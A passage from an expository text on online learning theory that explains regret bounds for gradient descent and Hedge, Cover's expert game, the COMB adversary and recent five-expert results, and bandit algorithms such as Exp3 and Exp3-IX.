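No rule can do much better, for the same reason as with experts. If a fair coin picks the loss x or −x in each round, every agent's expected gain is zero, while always playing the endpoint that is better in hindsight gains about 80 on average over 10,000 rounds. Orabona proves that the DG√T bound is optimal in general, up to a constant factor.

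The agent can set its learning rate without knowing T or G in advance, by dividing D/√2 by the square root of the sum of all squared slopes so far. Its regret is then at most √2 × D times the square root of the final sum. In the example this bound is at most 283, and it is much smaller if the opponent mostly uses gentle slopes.

### How a regulariser limits the opponent

Gradient descent seems wasteful because each update uses only the latest loss. Follow-the-leader instead plays the point with the lowest total loss so far. This works well in the guessing game, where it means guessing the average of all past numbers, but it fails with straight-line losses, as it did with two experts.

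Orabona's example uses the interval from −1 to 1. The first loss is −0.5x, and after that the opponent alternates between x and −x. The total loss so far is always −0.5x or 0.5x, so the leader is always the endpoint where the next loss equals 1. From round 2 onwards the agent incurs a loss of 1 per round, while an agent that stayed at 0 would incur none.

The opponent needs only a tiny change in the totals to send the agent from one end of the interval to the other. Follow-the-regularised-leader prevents this by adding a penalty for extreme points. The agent plays the point x that minimises

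(total past loss at x) + R(x)/η,

where the function R is called the regulariser. With R(x) = x²/2 and η = 0.02, the agent faced with a past total of −0.5x plays 0.01 instead of 1. The opponent can still catch it on the wrong side in every round, but each time it gains only 0.01.

An opponent can also exploit a strong regulariser by playing the loss −x in every round. The agent should move to 1 quickly, but the regulariser slows it down. The table gives the regret over 10,000 rounds for an agent that starts at 0.

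| Learning rate | Alternating losses | Same loss every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 26 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 |
| No regulariser | 10,000 | 1 |

An opponent who knows the learning rate can pick the worse column. The agent therefore has to choose a rate that is tolerable in both, although it would do better against either sequence if it knew which was coming.

### Gradient descent and Hedge as one method

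Prediction with expert advice is a special case of online convex optimisation. The point the agent chooses is its mixture over the N experts. Its expected loss is the sum of each expert's probability times that expert's loss, which is linear in the mixture and therefore convex. The experts are the corners of the set of mixtures. The corners alone do not form a convex set, but randomising lets the agent choose the points between them as well. This is why the opponent in the expert game may see the mixture but not the expert drawn from it.

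Follow-the-regularised-leader yields different rules depending on R.

- **Squared distance.** Let R(x) be half the squared distance from the origin. If the losses are linear and the agent can move without limit, the minimising point is −η times the sum of all past gradients. This is exactly where gradient descent arrives from the origin.
- **Negative entropy.** Let R(p) be the sum of p(i) ln p(i) over the experts, which is smallest when all probabilities are equal. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one expert to another must make no difference, so (ln p(i))/η minus expert i's total payoff is the same for every i. Each probability is then proportional to exp(η × total payoff), which is Hedge.

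If the losses are curved, the agent can replace each one with its tangent at the point it played. The worst-case bound stays the same, because the proof above used only the tangent.

The choice of regulariser matters most when there are many options. Gradient descent also works on mixtures, where D is √2 and G is √N/2 for payoffs measured from their midpoint of ½. Its bound is √(NT/2), which is Hedge's bound with N in place of ln N. Over 10,000 rounds, the gradient descent bound is 224 with 10 experts and 2,236 with 1,000, compared with 107 and 186 for Hedge. Entropy suits the geometry of mixtures, where a payoff vector can have a large Euclidean length even though no entry exceeds 1.

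### Curved losses and losses with several valleys

The opponent gets √T out of the agent with straight-line losses, and curvature takes much of this power away. A loss function is strongly convex with constant μ if it lies above each of its tangents by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. After t such losses, their total has a curvature of at least μt, so one more loss can shift its lowest point only by an amount of order 1/t. Gradient descent can then safely use the learning rate 1/(μt), and Orabona shows that

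regret ≤ (G²/2μ)(1 + ln T).

In the guessing game, μ and G are both 2, so the bound is 1 + ln T, or about 10 over 10,000 rounds. With these learning rates, each step of gradient descent moves the guess exactly to the average of all past numbers, which makes the algorithm identical to follow-the-leader. The new bound is a quarter of the earlier one, 4 + 4 ln T.

Slight curvature does not improve the regret bound when the game is short. With D = 2, G = 1 and μ = 0.01, the logarithmic bound over 10,000 rounds is about 510, which is worse than the bound of 200 that holds without curvature.

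Without convexity, an agent that does not randomise cannot guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose the opponent sees the agent's point in the interval from −1 to 1 and chooses a tent-shaped loss that is 1 at that point and falls to 0 at a distance of 1. The agent then incurs a loss of 1 in every round. The average loss over the interval is at most ½ in each round, so some fixed point has a total loss of at most T/2 over T rounds, and the agent's regret is at least T/2. The opponent cannot do this in the convex game, because a convex loss cannot have a peak in the middle of the set.

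Randomising restores the guarantee for non-convex losses, but the computation can be infeasible. Orabona leaves as an exercise the proof that regret of order √(dT ln T) is possible in d dimensions, for losses between 0 and 1 with slopes of at most 1. One method is to lay a grid over the set and run Hedge with every grid point as an expert. On the interval, 1,000 grid points keep expected regret over 10,000 rounds below about 200, including the loss from rounding to the grid. In ten dimensions, a grid of the same fineness has 10³⁰ points. The bound rises only to about 620, but no computer could store that many weights. Low regret against non-convex losses is therefore possible in principle, and convexity makes it achievable with little computation per round.

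### When the best point moves

All these guarantees compare the agent with a single fixed point, which may be a poor standard. Suppose the opponent plays the loss x for 5,000 rounds and then −x for another 5,000. Every fixed point has a total loss of 0, because its losses in the two halves cancel. Playing −1 in the first half and 1 in the second would give a total loss of −10,000.

Gradient descent with η = 0.02, starting from 0, does well here. It reaches −1 after 50 rounds, takes 100 rounds to move from −1 to 1 after the change, and ends with a total of about −9,874. Follow-the-regularised-leader with the squared-distance regulariser and the same η ends with a total of 1. It adds up all past slopes, and the first 5,000 outweigh the later ones almost until the end, so it stays at −1 for nearly the whole second half. Gradient descent adjusts faster because each update depends only on its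 current position and the latest slope. Both rules satisfy the regret bound, even though their totals differ by nearly 10,000 points.

*Dynamic regret* measures the agent against a sequence of points u₁, …, u_T instead of a single one. The proof for gradient descent needs only a small change. The distances no longer cancel completely, and each move of the comparator adds at most D/η times the length of the move. If P is the total length of all the moves, then

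dynamic regret ≤ D²/(2η) + DP/η + ηG²T/2.

In the example, P is 2 and the bound is 400, while the actual regret is about 126. The best learning rate now depends on P, which the agent does not know. The method from *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* removes the need to know P by running copies of the algorithm with many learning rates at once. Its regret is of order √(T(1 + P)), and Orabona describes this dependence on P as optimal.

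Such a bound is useful only if P grows more slowly than T. If a fair coin toss determines whether each round's function is x or −x, a comparator that always picks the better endpoint gains 1 per round, while no agent can expect to gain anything.

*Interval regret*, which Orabona calls strongly adaptive regret, is the agent's largest regret over any τ consecutive rounds, still measured against a fixed comparator. The follow-the-regularised-leader agent above has a regret of nearly 10,000 over the second half of the game, so this measure reveals its failure.

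An agent can keep interval regret low by starting a new copy of a learning algorithm in every round and combining the copies with a version of Hedge that lets new ones join at any time. For any stretch of rounds, one copy started in the first round of that stretch and is unaffected by earlier rounds. Over the second half of the example, Orabona's bound for this method is about 1,200. Another version needs less computation because it starts copies only for stretches whose lengths are powers of two, so in round 10,000 it runs 14 copies instead of 10,000. In both versions, regret over τ rounds grows like √τ, apart from logarithmic factors. The agent therefore has low regret per round on every long stretch, without forecasting when the opponent will change its behaviour.

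### Changing the order of moves

The bound for gradient descent includes the term ηG²T/2 because the agent moves before it sees the loss. An agent that saw each loss first could play the point with the lowest total loss, including the new one, and its regret would never be above zero. Results from 2026 show that a game halfway between these two cases reduces the usual regret by far more than half.

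The halfway case arises when two players take turns, as in some methods for training poker programs. Each point that a player picks is a reply to the other's last move, and then also faces the other's next move. *Alternating regret* captures this by counting every loss twice, once at the point the agent chose before seeing it and once at the point it chose next:

Σ [fₜ(xₜ) + fₜ(xₜ₊₁)] − 2 Σ fₜ(u).

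In *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization*, Hait, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) split alternating regret into ordinary regret and "cheating regret", which uses only the points chosen with knowledge of the loss. Cheating regret can easily be negative and so offset ordinary regret. With the alternating losses from Orabona's example, gradient descent incurs a loss of 0.01 in each round because it is on the wrong side. The same loss function is −0.01 at its next point.

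Hait and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of experts, Hedge keeps alternating regret over T rounds to order T^(1/3), well below √T. Two papers then independently found the best possible rate. Tao and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, give a modified Hedge whose alternating regret with N experts is at most 8 ln N when losses lie between −1 and 1. With 10 experts, this bound is about 18 for any number of rounds. Hedge's bound on ordinary regret, for the same number of experts and range of losses, is 215 over 10,000 rounds and 2,146 over a million.

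The modification uses the fact that the last loss will count again. In Zhang's version (*Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization*, 2026), the agent shifts its mixture further towards experts that have just done better than average, and makes a smaller adjustment for how far each expert was from the average. Plain Hedge lacks these corrections, and Tao and Zheng note that it cannot achieve regret below order T^(1/3).

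An opponent can still force some alternating regret by hiding which expert is best. In Zhang's construction, the opponent starts with all N experts as candidates, where N is a power of two, and in each round picks a random half of the remaining candidates to keep. Those experts get a loss of −1 and all others a loss of 1. The agent cannot know beforehand which half will be kept, so on average it falls at least 1 behind the eventual winner each round. Its next point cannot make up this difference because no expert beats the winner in that round. With 1,024 experts, this works for ten rounds, after which only one candidate remains.

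For general convex losses in d dimensions, both papers find an optimal rate of order d log(1 + T/d). The optimal rate must grow with T even on a two-dimensional disc.

If both players in a zero-sum game use the modified Hedge and take turns, their average strategies come within order (log N)/T of an equilibrium, compared with 1/√T from the usual argument based on ordinary regret. The improvement depends on the rules letting the agent respond to every loss. If losses count only at the points the agent chose in advance, an opponent can still force regret of order √T, even with two experts.

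## How an opponent plays to maximise regret

When there are many experts, an opponent can do little better than toss a separate coin for each one. With few experts, it can do better by choosing which of them earn points together. Over 10,000 rounds with two experts, separate coins cause an expected regret of about 28, while a single coin that decides which expert earns the point causes about 40. For long games, mathematicians have found the most damaging way to play with up to five experts, solving the five-expert case in autumn 2026.

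### Cover's game with two experts

In the game that Thomas Cover solved, exactly one of two experts is right in each round and earns a point. The opponent tosses a fair coin to decide which one, so the agent's expected score over T rounds is T/2 whatever it does. The two experts earn T points between them, so if they finish D points apart, the better one has T/2 + D/2. The agent's expected regret is therefore half the expected value of D.

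After one round the gap is always 1, so the expected regret is 0.5. After two rounds the gap is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the expected regret is again 0.5. After three rounds the gap is 3 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¾, which gives an expected regret of 0.75. For large T, the expected regret approaches the minimax regret for two experts, √(T/2π).

Expected regret grows only in rounds that begin with the experts tied, so the second round adds none. When one expert leads, the leader and the agent each earn half a point on average. When the experts are tied, whichever earns the point takes the lead, so the best total is certain to rise by 1, while the agent still earns ½ on average. Over three rounds, the experts are always tied before round 1 and are tied half the time before round 3. That makes 1.5 ties on average, each adding half a point of expected regret.

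The opponent could also give both experts the same reward in some rounds, but Gravin and colleagues explain why this does not help. Such a round leaves the gap unchanged, so the opponent could move all of these rounds to the end. Tossing the coin in those final rounds instead would never reduce the expected gap.

The agent can hold its regret to exactly this level. Its best rule is Thompson sampling with Cover's coin as the prior, which means following each expert with the probability that this expert would finish ahead. In the three-round game, it picks at random in round 1 and follows the leader with probability ¾ in round 2. In round 3, it follows an expert who is two points ahead, or picks at random if the two are level. The table shows the cases where expert 1 wins round 1, and the other cases are symmetric.

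| Winners of rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Best expert's total | Agent's expected total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.25 | 0.75 |

Every sequence of winners harms this agent equally. The opponent tosses a coin only because an agent who anticipated a pattern could exploit it.

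The coin may be a poor choice against a weaker agent. If an agent picks an expert at random in every round, the coin still causes a regret of 0.75 over three rounds, but an opponent who lets the same expert win every time causes a regret of 1.5. The coin guarantees a certain amount of regret against every agent, but the opponent must exploit the particular agent's weaknesses to cause more.

### Minimax duality

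Cover's coin illustrates a general theorem. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, proved that the minimax regret of an online convex optimisation game does not change if the opponent has to reveal its plans first. In the game with experts, this means that

minimax regret = max over P of E[max over i of Σ g(i, t) − Σ m(t)].

Here P is any random process that could generate the payoffs, and g(i, t) is again the payoff of expert i in round t. m(t) is the highest expected payoff of any expert in round t, given everything that happened before. An agent that knows P and always follows the expert with the highest expected payoff earns m(t) on average. This agent can be thought of as a Bayesian with a correct prior.

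The proof works backwards from the last round.

1. In the original game, the opponent sets the last payoffs knowing the agent's mixture. Letting it choose a probability distribution over payoffs instead changes nothing, since it can put all the probability on the most damaging ones.
2. Both sides now choose from convex sets, and the expected regret is linear in each side's choice. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the value is the same whichever side commits first.
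3. The opponent can therefore announce its distribution, and the agent can reply with the best expert.
4. The same argument applies to the round before, with the value of the last round built in, and so on back to round 1.

For general losses, the theorem needs the agent's set to be convex and compact and the losses to be bounded, continuous and convex. If the agent can randomise, the losses need not be convex.

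The theorem implies that there is always a random process that causes expected regret equal to the worst-case regret, or as close to it as one likes, even for an agent that knows the process perfectly. This agent still incurs regret because it doesn't know how the random draws will turn out, so worst-case regret need not come from ignorance of the opponent's plans.

Duality also lets researchers prove that a good agent exists without constructing one. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) uses it for an agent that assigns labels to objects, possibly from an infinite set of labels, and competes with the best rule in some class. In the proof, the opponent announces the odds of each label before the agent responds. The paper shows that the best achievable regret is of order √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension of the class, a limit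 on how many mistakes a good learner makes when one of the rules is perfect. This closes a logarithmic gap that earlier work had left between the upper and lower bounds.

### Keeping the options equally attractive

The opponent has to consider both terms in the regret formula. It wants payoffs that the agent cannot predict, but it also needs some fixed choice to do well in hindsight.

Abernethy and colleagues give an example in which an opponent neglects the comparator, which here is the best fixed guess. The agent guesses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the distance to the true number. The opponent draws the number from an interval 1/T wide that moves steadily from 0 to 1 over the game's T rounds. An agent that knows this plan guesses the middle of each interval and loses about ¼ in total. A fixed guess can't follow the interval, so even the best one, ½, loses about T/4. Over 10,000 rounds,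 the agent's regret is about −2,500.

If the opponent draws from the same distribution in every round, expected regret cannot be negative in the dual game, where the agent knows the distribution, but it can be tiny. Suppose the coin in Cover's game favours expert 1 with probability q. The agent knows q, so it follows expert 1 if q is above ½.

| Probability q that expert 1 is right | Expected regret over 10,000 rounds |
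|---|---|
| 0.500 | 39.9 |
| 0.505 | 8.3 |
| 0.510 | 0.8 |
| 0.600 | Almost 0 |

A slight bias removes most of the regret. When q is 0.51, expert 1 finishes about 200 points ahead on average, so the best expert in hindsight is nearly always the one the agent followed. The agent cannot know in advance which expert will finish ahead when q is ½.

Abernethy and colleagues explain this with Jensen's inequality, which compares a function's average value with its value at the average input. The best expert's payoff per round is the larger of q and 1 − q, so its graph is a V with its point at ½. In an actual game, the best expert's payoff depends in the same way on the observed share of wins. If that share deviates from ½ in either direction, the payoff rises. Around 0.6, the graph is a straight line, so deviations in the two directions cancel out.

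Gravin and colleagues prove that an optimal opponent can always be balanced, meaning that all experts have the same expected payoff in every round, whatever has happened so far. Informally, a Bayesian agent already earns as much as the most promising expert, so if the opponent raises the other experts' expected payoffs to the same level, the agent earns no more, and the best total in hindsight cannot fall.

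Against a balanced opponent, all agents have the same expected regret, so one can calculate it without mentioning the agent at all:

expected regret = E[highest total − average total].

Like the gap in Cover's game, this difference grows in expectation only when two or more experts tie for the lead. While one expert leads alone, its total and the average rise at the same expected rate. The opponent therefore needs a balanced random walk in which the leader and the runner-up tie as often as possible.

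### The COMB strategy

Gravin and colleagues also show that the opponent needs only payoffs of 0 and 1 and can choose each round's move from a finite list of balanced distributions. They used this to compute optimal play for small games. With four experts, the optimal move already depended on the experts' exact totals as well as their order. The results nevertheless suggested a simple rule, which they called COMB, that might be nearly optimal in long games.

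In every round, the opponent ranks the experts by their totals and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experts ranked first, third, fifth and so on earn a point, and on tails, those ranked second, fourth and so on earn one. Suppose five experts have 12, 10, 9, 5 and 2 points. Heads changes the totals to 13, 10, 10, 5 and 3, and tails changes them to 12, 11, 9, 6 and 2. Each expert has an expected payoff of ½ per round, and the gap between any two neighbours in the ranking changes by one point.

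A string of ones and zeros can describe a rule of this kind, with one digit for each expert in rank order. COMB for five experts is 10101. The string 01010 describes the same rule, because the coin decides whether the experts marked 1 or those marked 0 earn the points.

For two experts, COMB is the same as Cover's coin toss. For three, Gravin and colleagues proved that COMB is optimal in the limit of long games, as is the rule 100, which sets the leader against the other two. For four, they calculated the regret COMB causes, by translating the game into a particle's random walk between two walls, but could not prove that no opponent does better. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020) proved this in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*.

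Gravin and colleagues conjectured that COMB is asymptotically optimal for every number of experts, meaning that any other opponent's advantage over it shrinks towards zero, as a share of the regret, as the game gets longer. Chase (2019) gave the first evidence against this in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*. He used a computer to compare COMB with the rule 10100, which differs only in moving the last-placed expert to the other group, and found strong evidence that COMB is not optimal for five experts. Proving results for five experts required a different method.

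### A differential equation for the value of the game

That method treats a long game as nearly continuous. It is simplest when the length of the game is random, so suppose the game stops with probability δ before each round. With δ = 1/10,000, the game lasts about 10,000 rounds on average, and the gaps between experts are typically around 1/√δ, or 100 points, while a single round changes them by at most one point.

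All totals are in units of 1/√δ. Let xᵢ be the agent's regret so far relative to expert i, and let u(x) be the expected final regret if both sides play optimally from there. In each round, the opponent rewards the experts marked by ones in a string v, and the expected change in u has three parts.

- **Slope.** The regrets relative to the paid experts rise, which changes u by √δ times the sum of its slopes in those directions. The agent's own expected payoff reduces u by √δ times the total probability it gave to those experts.
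- **Curvature.** The slopes themselves change during the step. This adds (δ/2) × D²ᵥu, where D²ᵥu is the second derivative of u in the direction v.
- **Stopping.** With probability δ the game ends, and the highest xᵢ replaces u.

The slope terms are of order √δ and dwarf the others. If the agent gave the experts probabilities other than the slopes of u, the opponent could choose a v with a larger total slope than probability and profit from the difference. The agent must therefore follow each expert i with a probability equal to the slope of u in the direction xᵢ. (These slopes are never negative and add up to 1, because one more point of regret relative to every expert adds one point to u.) The slope terms then cancel, and the opponent can only choose the direction with the greatest curvature. Setting the sum of the other two parts to zero gives

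u(x) − ½ × [max over v of D²ᵥu(x)] = max over i of xᵢ.

Nadejda Drenska and Robert Kohn proved in 2020 that the value of the actual game, suitably rescaled, converges to the solution of this equation as δ goes to zero. For long games, the gradient of this solution gives the agent's mixture, and its direction of greatest curvature gives the opponent's move. The opponent then tosses a coin to decide whether the experts marked by ones or the others earn the points, which keeps the game balanced.

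The case of two experts takes only a few lines. Let y be the leader's advantage and f(y) the value of u when the agent's regret is y relative to the leader and 0 relative to the other expert. The opponent's direction is (1, 0), so the equation becomes

f − ½f″ = y.

Its solutions are y + Ae^(−√2y) + Be^(√2y). Regret cannot grow exponentially with the lead, so B is zero. When the experts are level, the agent must follow each with probability ½, so f′(0) = ½. This gives A = 1/(2√2) and therefore

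f(y) = y + e^(−√2y)/(2√2).

From a tied start the value is 1/(2√2), or about 0.354. Dividing by √δ converts this into points, so with δ = 1/10,000 the expected regret is 35.4 points.

The agent follows the leading expert with probability f′(y) = 1 − ½e^(−√2y). If the leader is 50 points ahead in this game, y is 0.5 and the agent follows the trailing expert about a quarter of the time. The curvature of f is greatest at y = 0 and shrinks as the gap widens, in line with the finding that regret grows only at ties.

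The case of three experts is hardly more difficult, because an optimal direction again extends to infinity at one end, so one can discard the growing exponential. With four or five experts, the lines along which one solves the equation end at a tie between experts on both sides, so both exponentials remain and one has to solve for the values at the two ends together.

### Exact regret for two to five experts

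The table gives the value u(0) from a tied start, the regret it implies when δ = 1/10,000, and the regret in a game of exactly 10,000 rounds.

| Experts | u(0) | Random length, δ = 1/10,000 | Exactly 10,000 rounds | Hedge's bound, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | √2/4 ≈ 0.354 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 58.9 |
| 3 | √2/3 ≈ 0.471 | 47.1 | 53.2 | 74.1 |
| 4 | π/(4√2) ≈ 0.555 | 55.5 | 62.7 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 45π²/(512√2) ≈ 0.613 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 89.7 |

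Regret is higher by a factor of 2/√π, or about 1.13, when both sides know the length of the game than when the length is random. If the same opponent strategy is optimal in both versions, the regret with a random length is the average of c√T over the possible lengths T, for some constant c. Long games raise this average less than short games lower it, because √T grows more slowly as T increases.

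Hedge's bound exceeds the minimax regret by 48% with two experts and by 30% with five. Part of this gap exists because Hedge itself is suboptimal. Gravin and colleagues proved that the optimal agent is neither a version of Hedge nor a random mixture of several versions.

### Five experts

*An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) solves the equation for five experts and confirms that Chase's alternative is a better rule than COMB. The direction 10100 has the greatest curvature in every state of the game. COMB matches it only where the top two experts are tied and the third and fourth are also tied.

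With totals of 10, 10, 7, 7 and 3, for example, no move is better than COMB. If the first total is 11 instead, COMB is strictly worse than 10100. States with both ties form a three-dimensional set within a five-dimensional space, so they make up a vanishing share of all states.

Calder and Drenska began by assuming that 10100 is optimal. This removes the maximum from the equation and leaves an ordinary differential equation along each line in that direction. Symmetry determines the values at the ends of the lines, because u must have equal slopes for two tied experts. The resulting system of equations has an explicit solution, with different formulas in three regions.

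The harder task was to show that no other direction ever has greater curvature. There are 16 directions to compare, counting a string and its complement as one. Calder and Drenska reduced the comparison to 21 inequalities in a single variable and proved them by computer, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. They developed the proof with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and checked most of it in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This check does not cover the step that identifies their formula as the unique solution of the equation.

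The result is more secure because Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026) derived it independently in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*. They assumed the same rule but described the gaps between the experts as a continuous random process that reflects whenever two experts draw level. They expressed the expected regret in terms of the time this process spends at its boundary, a continuous counterpart of counting ties, and proved the inequalities with general arguments that don't rely on a computer program. Both groups obtain 45π²/(512√2) from a tied start.

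The conclusion also holds when both sides know the number of rounds. In *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, Calder and Drenska (2026) convert the solution for random lengths into one for a fixed horizon. They use a Laplace transform, a standard way of recovering a function of time from a weighted average over all times. They find that the regret is about 0.692√T, that 10100 is again optimal in every state, and that COMB is optimal only in states with the two ties.

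### Six or more experts

In *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, Calder and Drenska (2026) prove that with six or more experts, no fixed rule based only on the experts' ranking is optimal in every state. They do this by eliminating the candidate rules.

1. Suppose a rule is optimal everywhere for six experts. When the last expert is far behind, it has almost no chance of finishing first, and the game is practically one with five. The first five digits of the rule must therefore be optimal for five experts.
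2. The only rule that is optimal everywhere for five experts is 10100, apart from its complement, so the longer rule must begin with these digits. This already excludes COMB, which begins with 10101.
3. When one expert is far ahead, an optimal rule can group at most one other expert with the leader. The third-ranked expert already fills that place, so all later digits are zero.
4. That leaves 101000 and its longer versions. Calder and Drenska test it in states where three experts share the lead and the rest are level behind them. If the rule were optimal everywhere, u would have to curve more sharply there than the equation allows.

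Choosing at random between several ranking rules with fixed probabilities doesn't help either, because each rule would have to be optimal everywhere. The optimal opponent has to consider how far apart the experts are. Nobody has yet described its strategy for six or more experts.

The minimax regret for six experts is also unknown. With δ = 1/10,000, a bound by Vladimir Kobzar, Robert Kohn and Zhilei Wang puts it above about 61.5, and one by Calder and Drenska puts it below about 70.6. They show that the minimax regret for N experts approaches √(π ln N/8)/√δ when N is very large.

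The agent's best play is known in one situation, when a single expert is far ahead. For example, if one expert in this game leads five tied experts by 300 points, the agent should follow each of the five about 0.3% of the time.

### COMB from a tied start

These theorems do not by themselves refute the conjecture about COMB, which concerns only the total regret in a game that starts with all experts level. With five experts, COMB is optimal at that starting point. To refute the conjecture, one must show that an opponent who plays COMB from there loses a lasting share of the regret.

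The states reached after COMB is played make this likely. If COMB is applied to totals of 10, 10, 7, 7 and 3 and the coin lands heads, the new totals are 11, 10, 8, 7 and 4, which breaks both ties. But a gap of one point is negligible in a long game, and near the states where COMB is optimal, it is only slightly worse than 10100. The total effect depends on how far the totals drift from those states and how much of the game they spend away from them. The differential equation gives the regret that the opponent loses by using COMB in each state, but a proof must also track which states the game passes through.

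Calder and Drenska have announced a proof that COMB is not asymptotically optimal for five or more experts. In November 2026 they still listed the paper as in preparation, and it had not appeared by early December. Until it does, the evidence against the conjecture consists of numerical work such as Chase's and the proof that COMB is suboptimal in almost every state.

COMB is a fairly good strategy even if the conjecture is false. Kobzar, Kohn and Wang proved that in long games with a fixed horizon it causes at least as much regret as an opponent who flips a separate fair coin for each expert in every round. With five experts and 10,000 rounds, the coin flips cause a regret of about 58, and no opponent can force more than about 69 on an optimal agent. COMB therefore achieves at least 84% of the maximum. This guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of experts grows, because the regret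 from coin flips gets closer to the maximum.

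## What the opponent knows when it sets the payoffs

To play COMB, an opponent needs to know only the payoffs it has already set. Many opponents know more, and the agent's guarantees depend on how much they know.

| What the opponent sees before it sets the payoffs | Can the agent be no-regret? |
|---|---|
| Nothing of the agent's play | Yes |
| The agent's earlier actions | Yes |
| The agent's earlier actions and current mixture | Yes |
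| The action that the agent has just drawn | No |

*Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) calls an opponent oblivious if it ignores the agent's past actions and adaptive if its payoffs may depend on them.

An opponent who sees the mixture still cannot break Hedge's guarantee, because the proof holds for any payoffs the opponent picks. With full feedback, Hedge's mixture depends only on past payoffs, not on the agent's draws, so an opponent who knows the learning rate can compute every mixture in advance without observing the game.

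An opponent that sees the draw can treat any agent like a deterministic one. With two actions, it assigns a payoff of 0 to the action drawn and 1 to the other, which again forces a regret of at least T/2. With ten actions, it can assign 1 to each of the nine actions not drawn. The best single action then earns at least 9,000 points over 10,000 rounds.

An opponent can force regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds T by guessing the agent's draw only slightly better than chance. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round the opponent guesses which one the agent will draw, then gives a payoff of 0 to that action and 1 to the other. If the guess is right in a fraction α of the rounds, the agent earns (1 − α)T and the better action earns at least T/2, so regret is at least (α − ½)T. An opponent who is right 51% of the time therefore forces a regret of at least 100 over 10,000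 rounds and 10,000 over a million. Hedge's regret bounds for the same numbers of rounds are 59 and 589 when the opponent sees only the mixture.

### Expected regret and pseudo-regret

Once the opponent reacts to the agent's draws, the best action in hindsight can depend on those draws. It then matters whether one averages over the draws before or after choosing the comparator:

- expected regret = E[max over i of Σ g(i, t) − Σ g(a(t), t)]
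- pseudo-regret = max over i of E[Σ g(i, t) − Σ g(a(t), t)]

Pseudo-regret and expected regret are equal if the opponent fixes its payoffs in advance, but they can differ greatly against an adaptive opponent. Suppose an agent with two actions picks one at random in round 1, picks again at random in round 2, and repeats its second choice for the rest of the game. The opponent gives no points in the first two rounds. From round 3 onwards, it gives 1 point per round to the action the agent chose in round 1 and 0 to the other. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent earns 4,999 points on average, and so does each action, so pseudo-regret is 0. But in every run one of the actions earns 9,998 points, so expected regret is 4,999. A bound on pseudo-regret therefore doesn't rule out an agent that never learns.

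### Bandit feedback and Exp3

Hedge requires the payoff of every action. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a classifier that chooses among ten labels and may learn only whether its choice was right. An agent with this kind of feedback, called bandit feedback, has to estimate the payoffs it did not observe.

The standard method is Exp3, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 2002. The agent estimates the payoff of the action it drew by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of drawing that action. It records an estimate of 0 for every other action and updates its weights as in Hedge. If an action's payoff is 0.6 and the agent draws it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 6 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.6, the true payoff.

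Auer and his co-authors proved a regret bound of 2√(e − 1) × √(TN ln N). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,260, compared with about 107 for Hedge with full feedback. Their version also plays uniformly at random in a small share of rounds, because a single huge payoff estimate could otherwise inflate an action's weight.

The agent can avoid this by using losses, defined as 1 minus the payoff, because a large loss estimate can only shrink a weight. Neu gives a pseudo-regret bound of √(2TN ln N), or about 679, for this version.

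One can see where the extra N comes from by returning to Hedge's bound, (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The second term reflects how much the payoffs vary within a round. For estimated losses, the corresponding quantity is η/2 times the average of Σ p(i) × (estimate for i)². The estimate for action i is at most 1/p(i), and it differs from 0 only with probability p(i), so its average square is at most 1/p(i). Multiplying by p(i) leaves at most 1 for each action and N in total. The bound becomes

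(ln N)/η + ηTN/2,

which is smallest at √(2TN ln N). That is 2√N times Hedge's bound. With ten actions, the agent needs about 400,000 rounds to bring the guaranteed regret per round down to the level that Hedge reaches in 10,000.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. According to Gofer and Gilboa, Exp3's rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and a later algorithm by Audibert and Bubeck removes the logarithm against oblivious opponents.

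### Exp3-IX and adaptive opponents

Exp3's loss estimates are right on average but can be badly wrong in a single game. If the agent draws an action with probability 1/1,000 and the action's loss is 1, Exp3 estimates that loss as 1,000 when the agent draws the action and 0 otherwise. Neu explains that these fluctuations are too large for Exp3 to keep its actual regret low with high probability.

The limits of a pseudo-regret bound matter more against an adaptive opponent. The bound covers each action separately, averaged over all the agent's draws, but the opponent can choose which action to favour after seeing some of those draws. The agent therefore needs a bound that holds for all actions at once in nearly every game.

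An older variant, Exp3.P, raises the payoff estimates of rarely drawn actions and forces the agent to explore. Such methods typically choose actions uniformly at random in at least about √(NT) rounds, or about 316 rounds in the example. If most actions are bad, most of these rounds are wasted.

Exp3-IX instead divides the observed loss by p + γ, where p is the action's probability and γ is a small constant equal to half the learning rate. With the learning rate that suits the example, γ is about 0.0034, so the estimate for the rarely drawn action is about 228 instead of 1,000. The estimate is too low on average, which makes the action look better than it is and keeps the agent from abandoning it. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) calls this "merely pretending to explore", since the method distorts the estimates without directly changing the draws.

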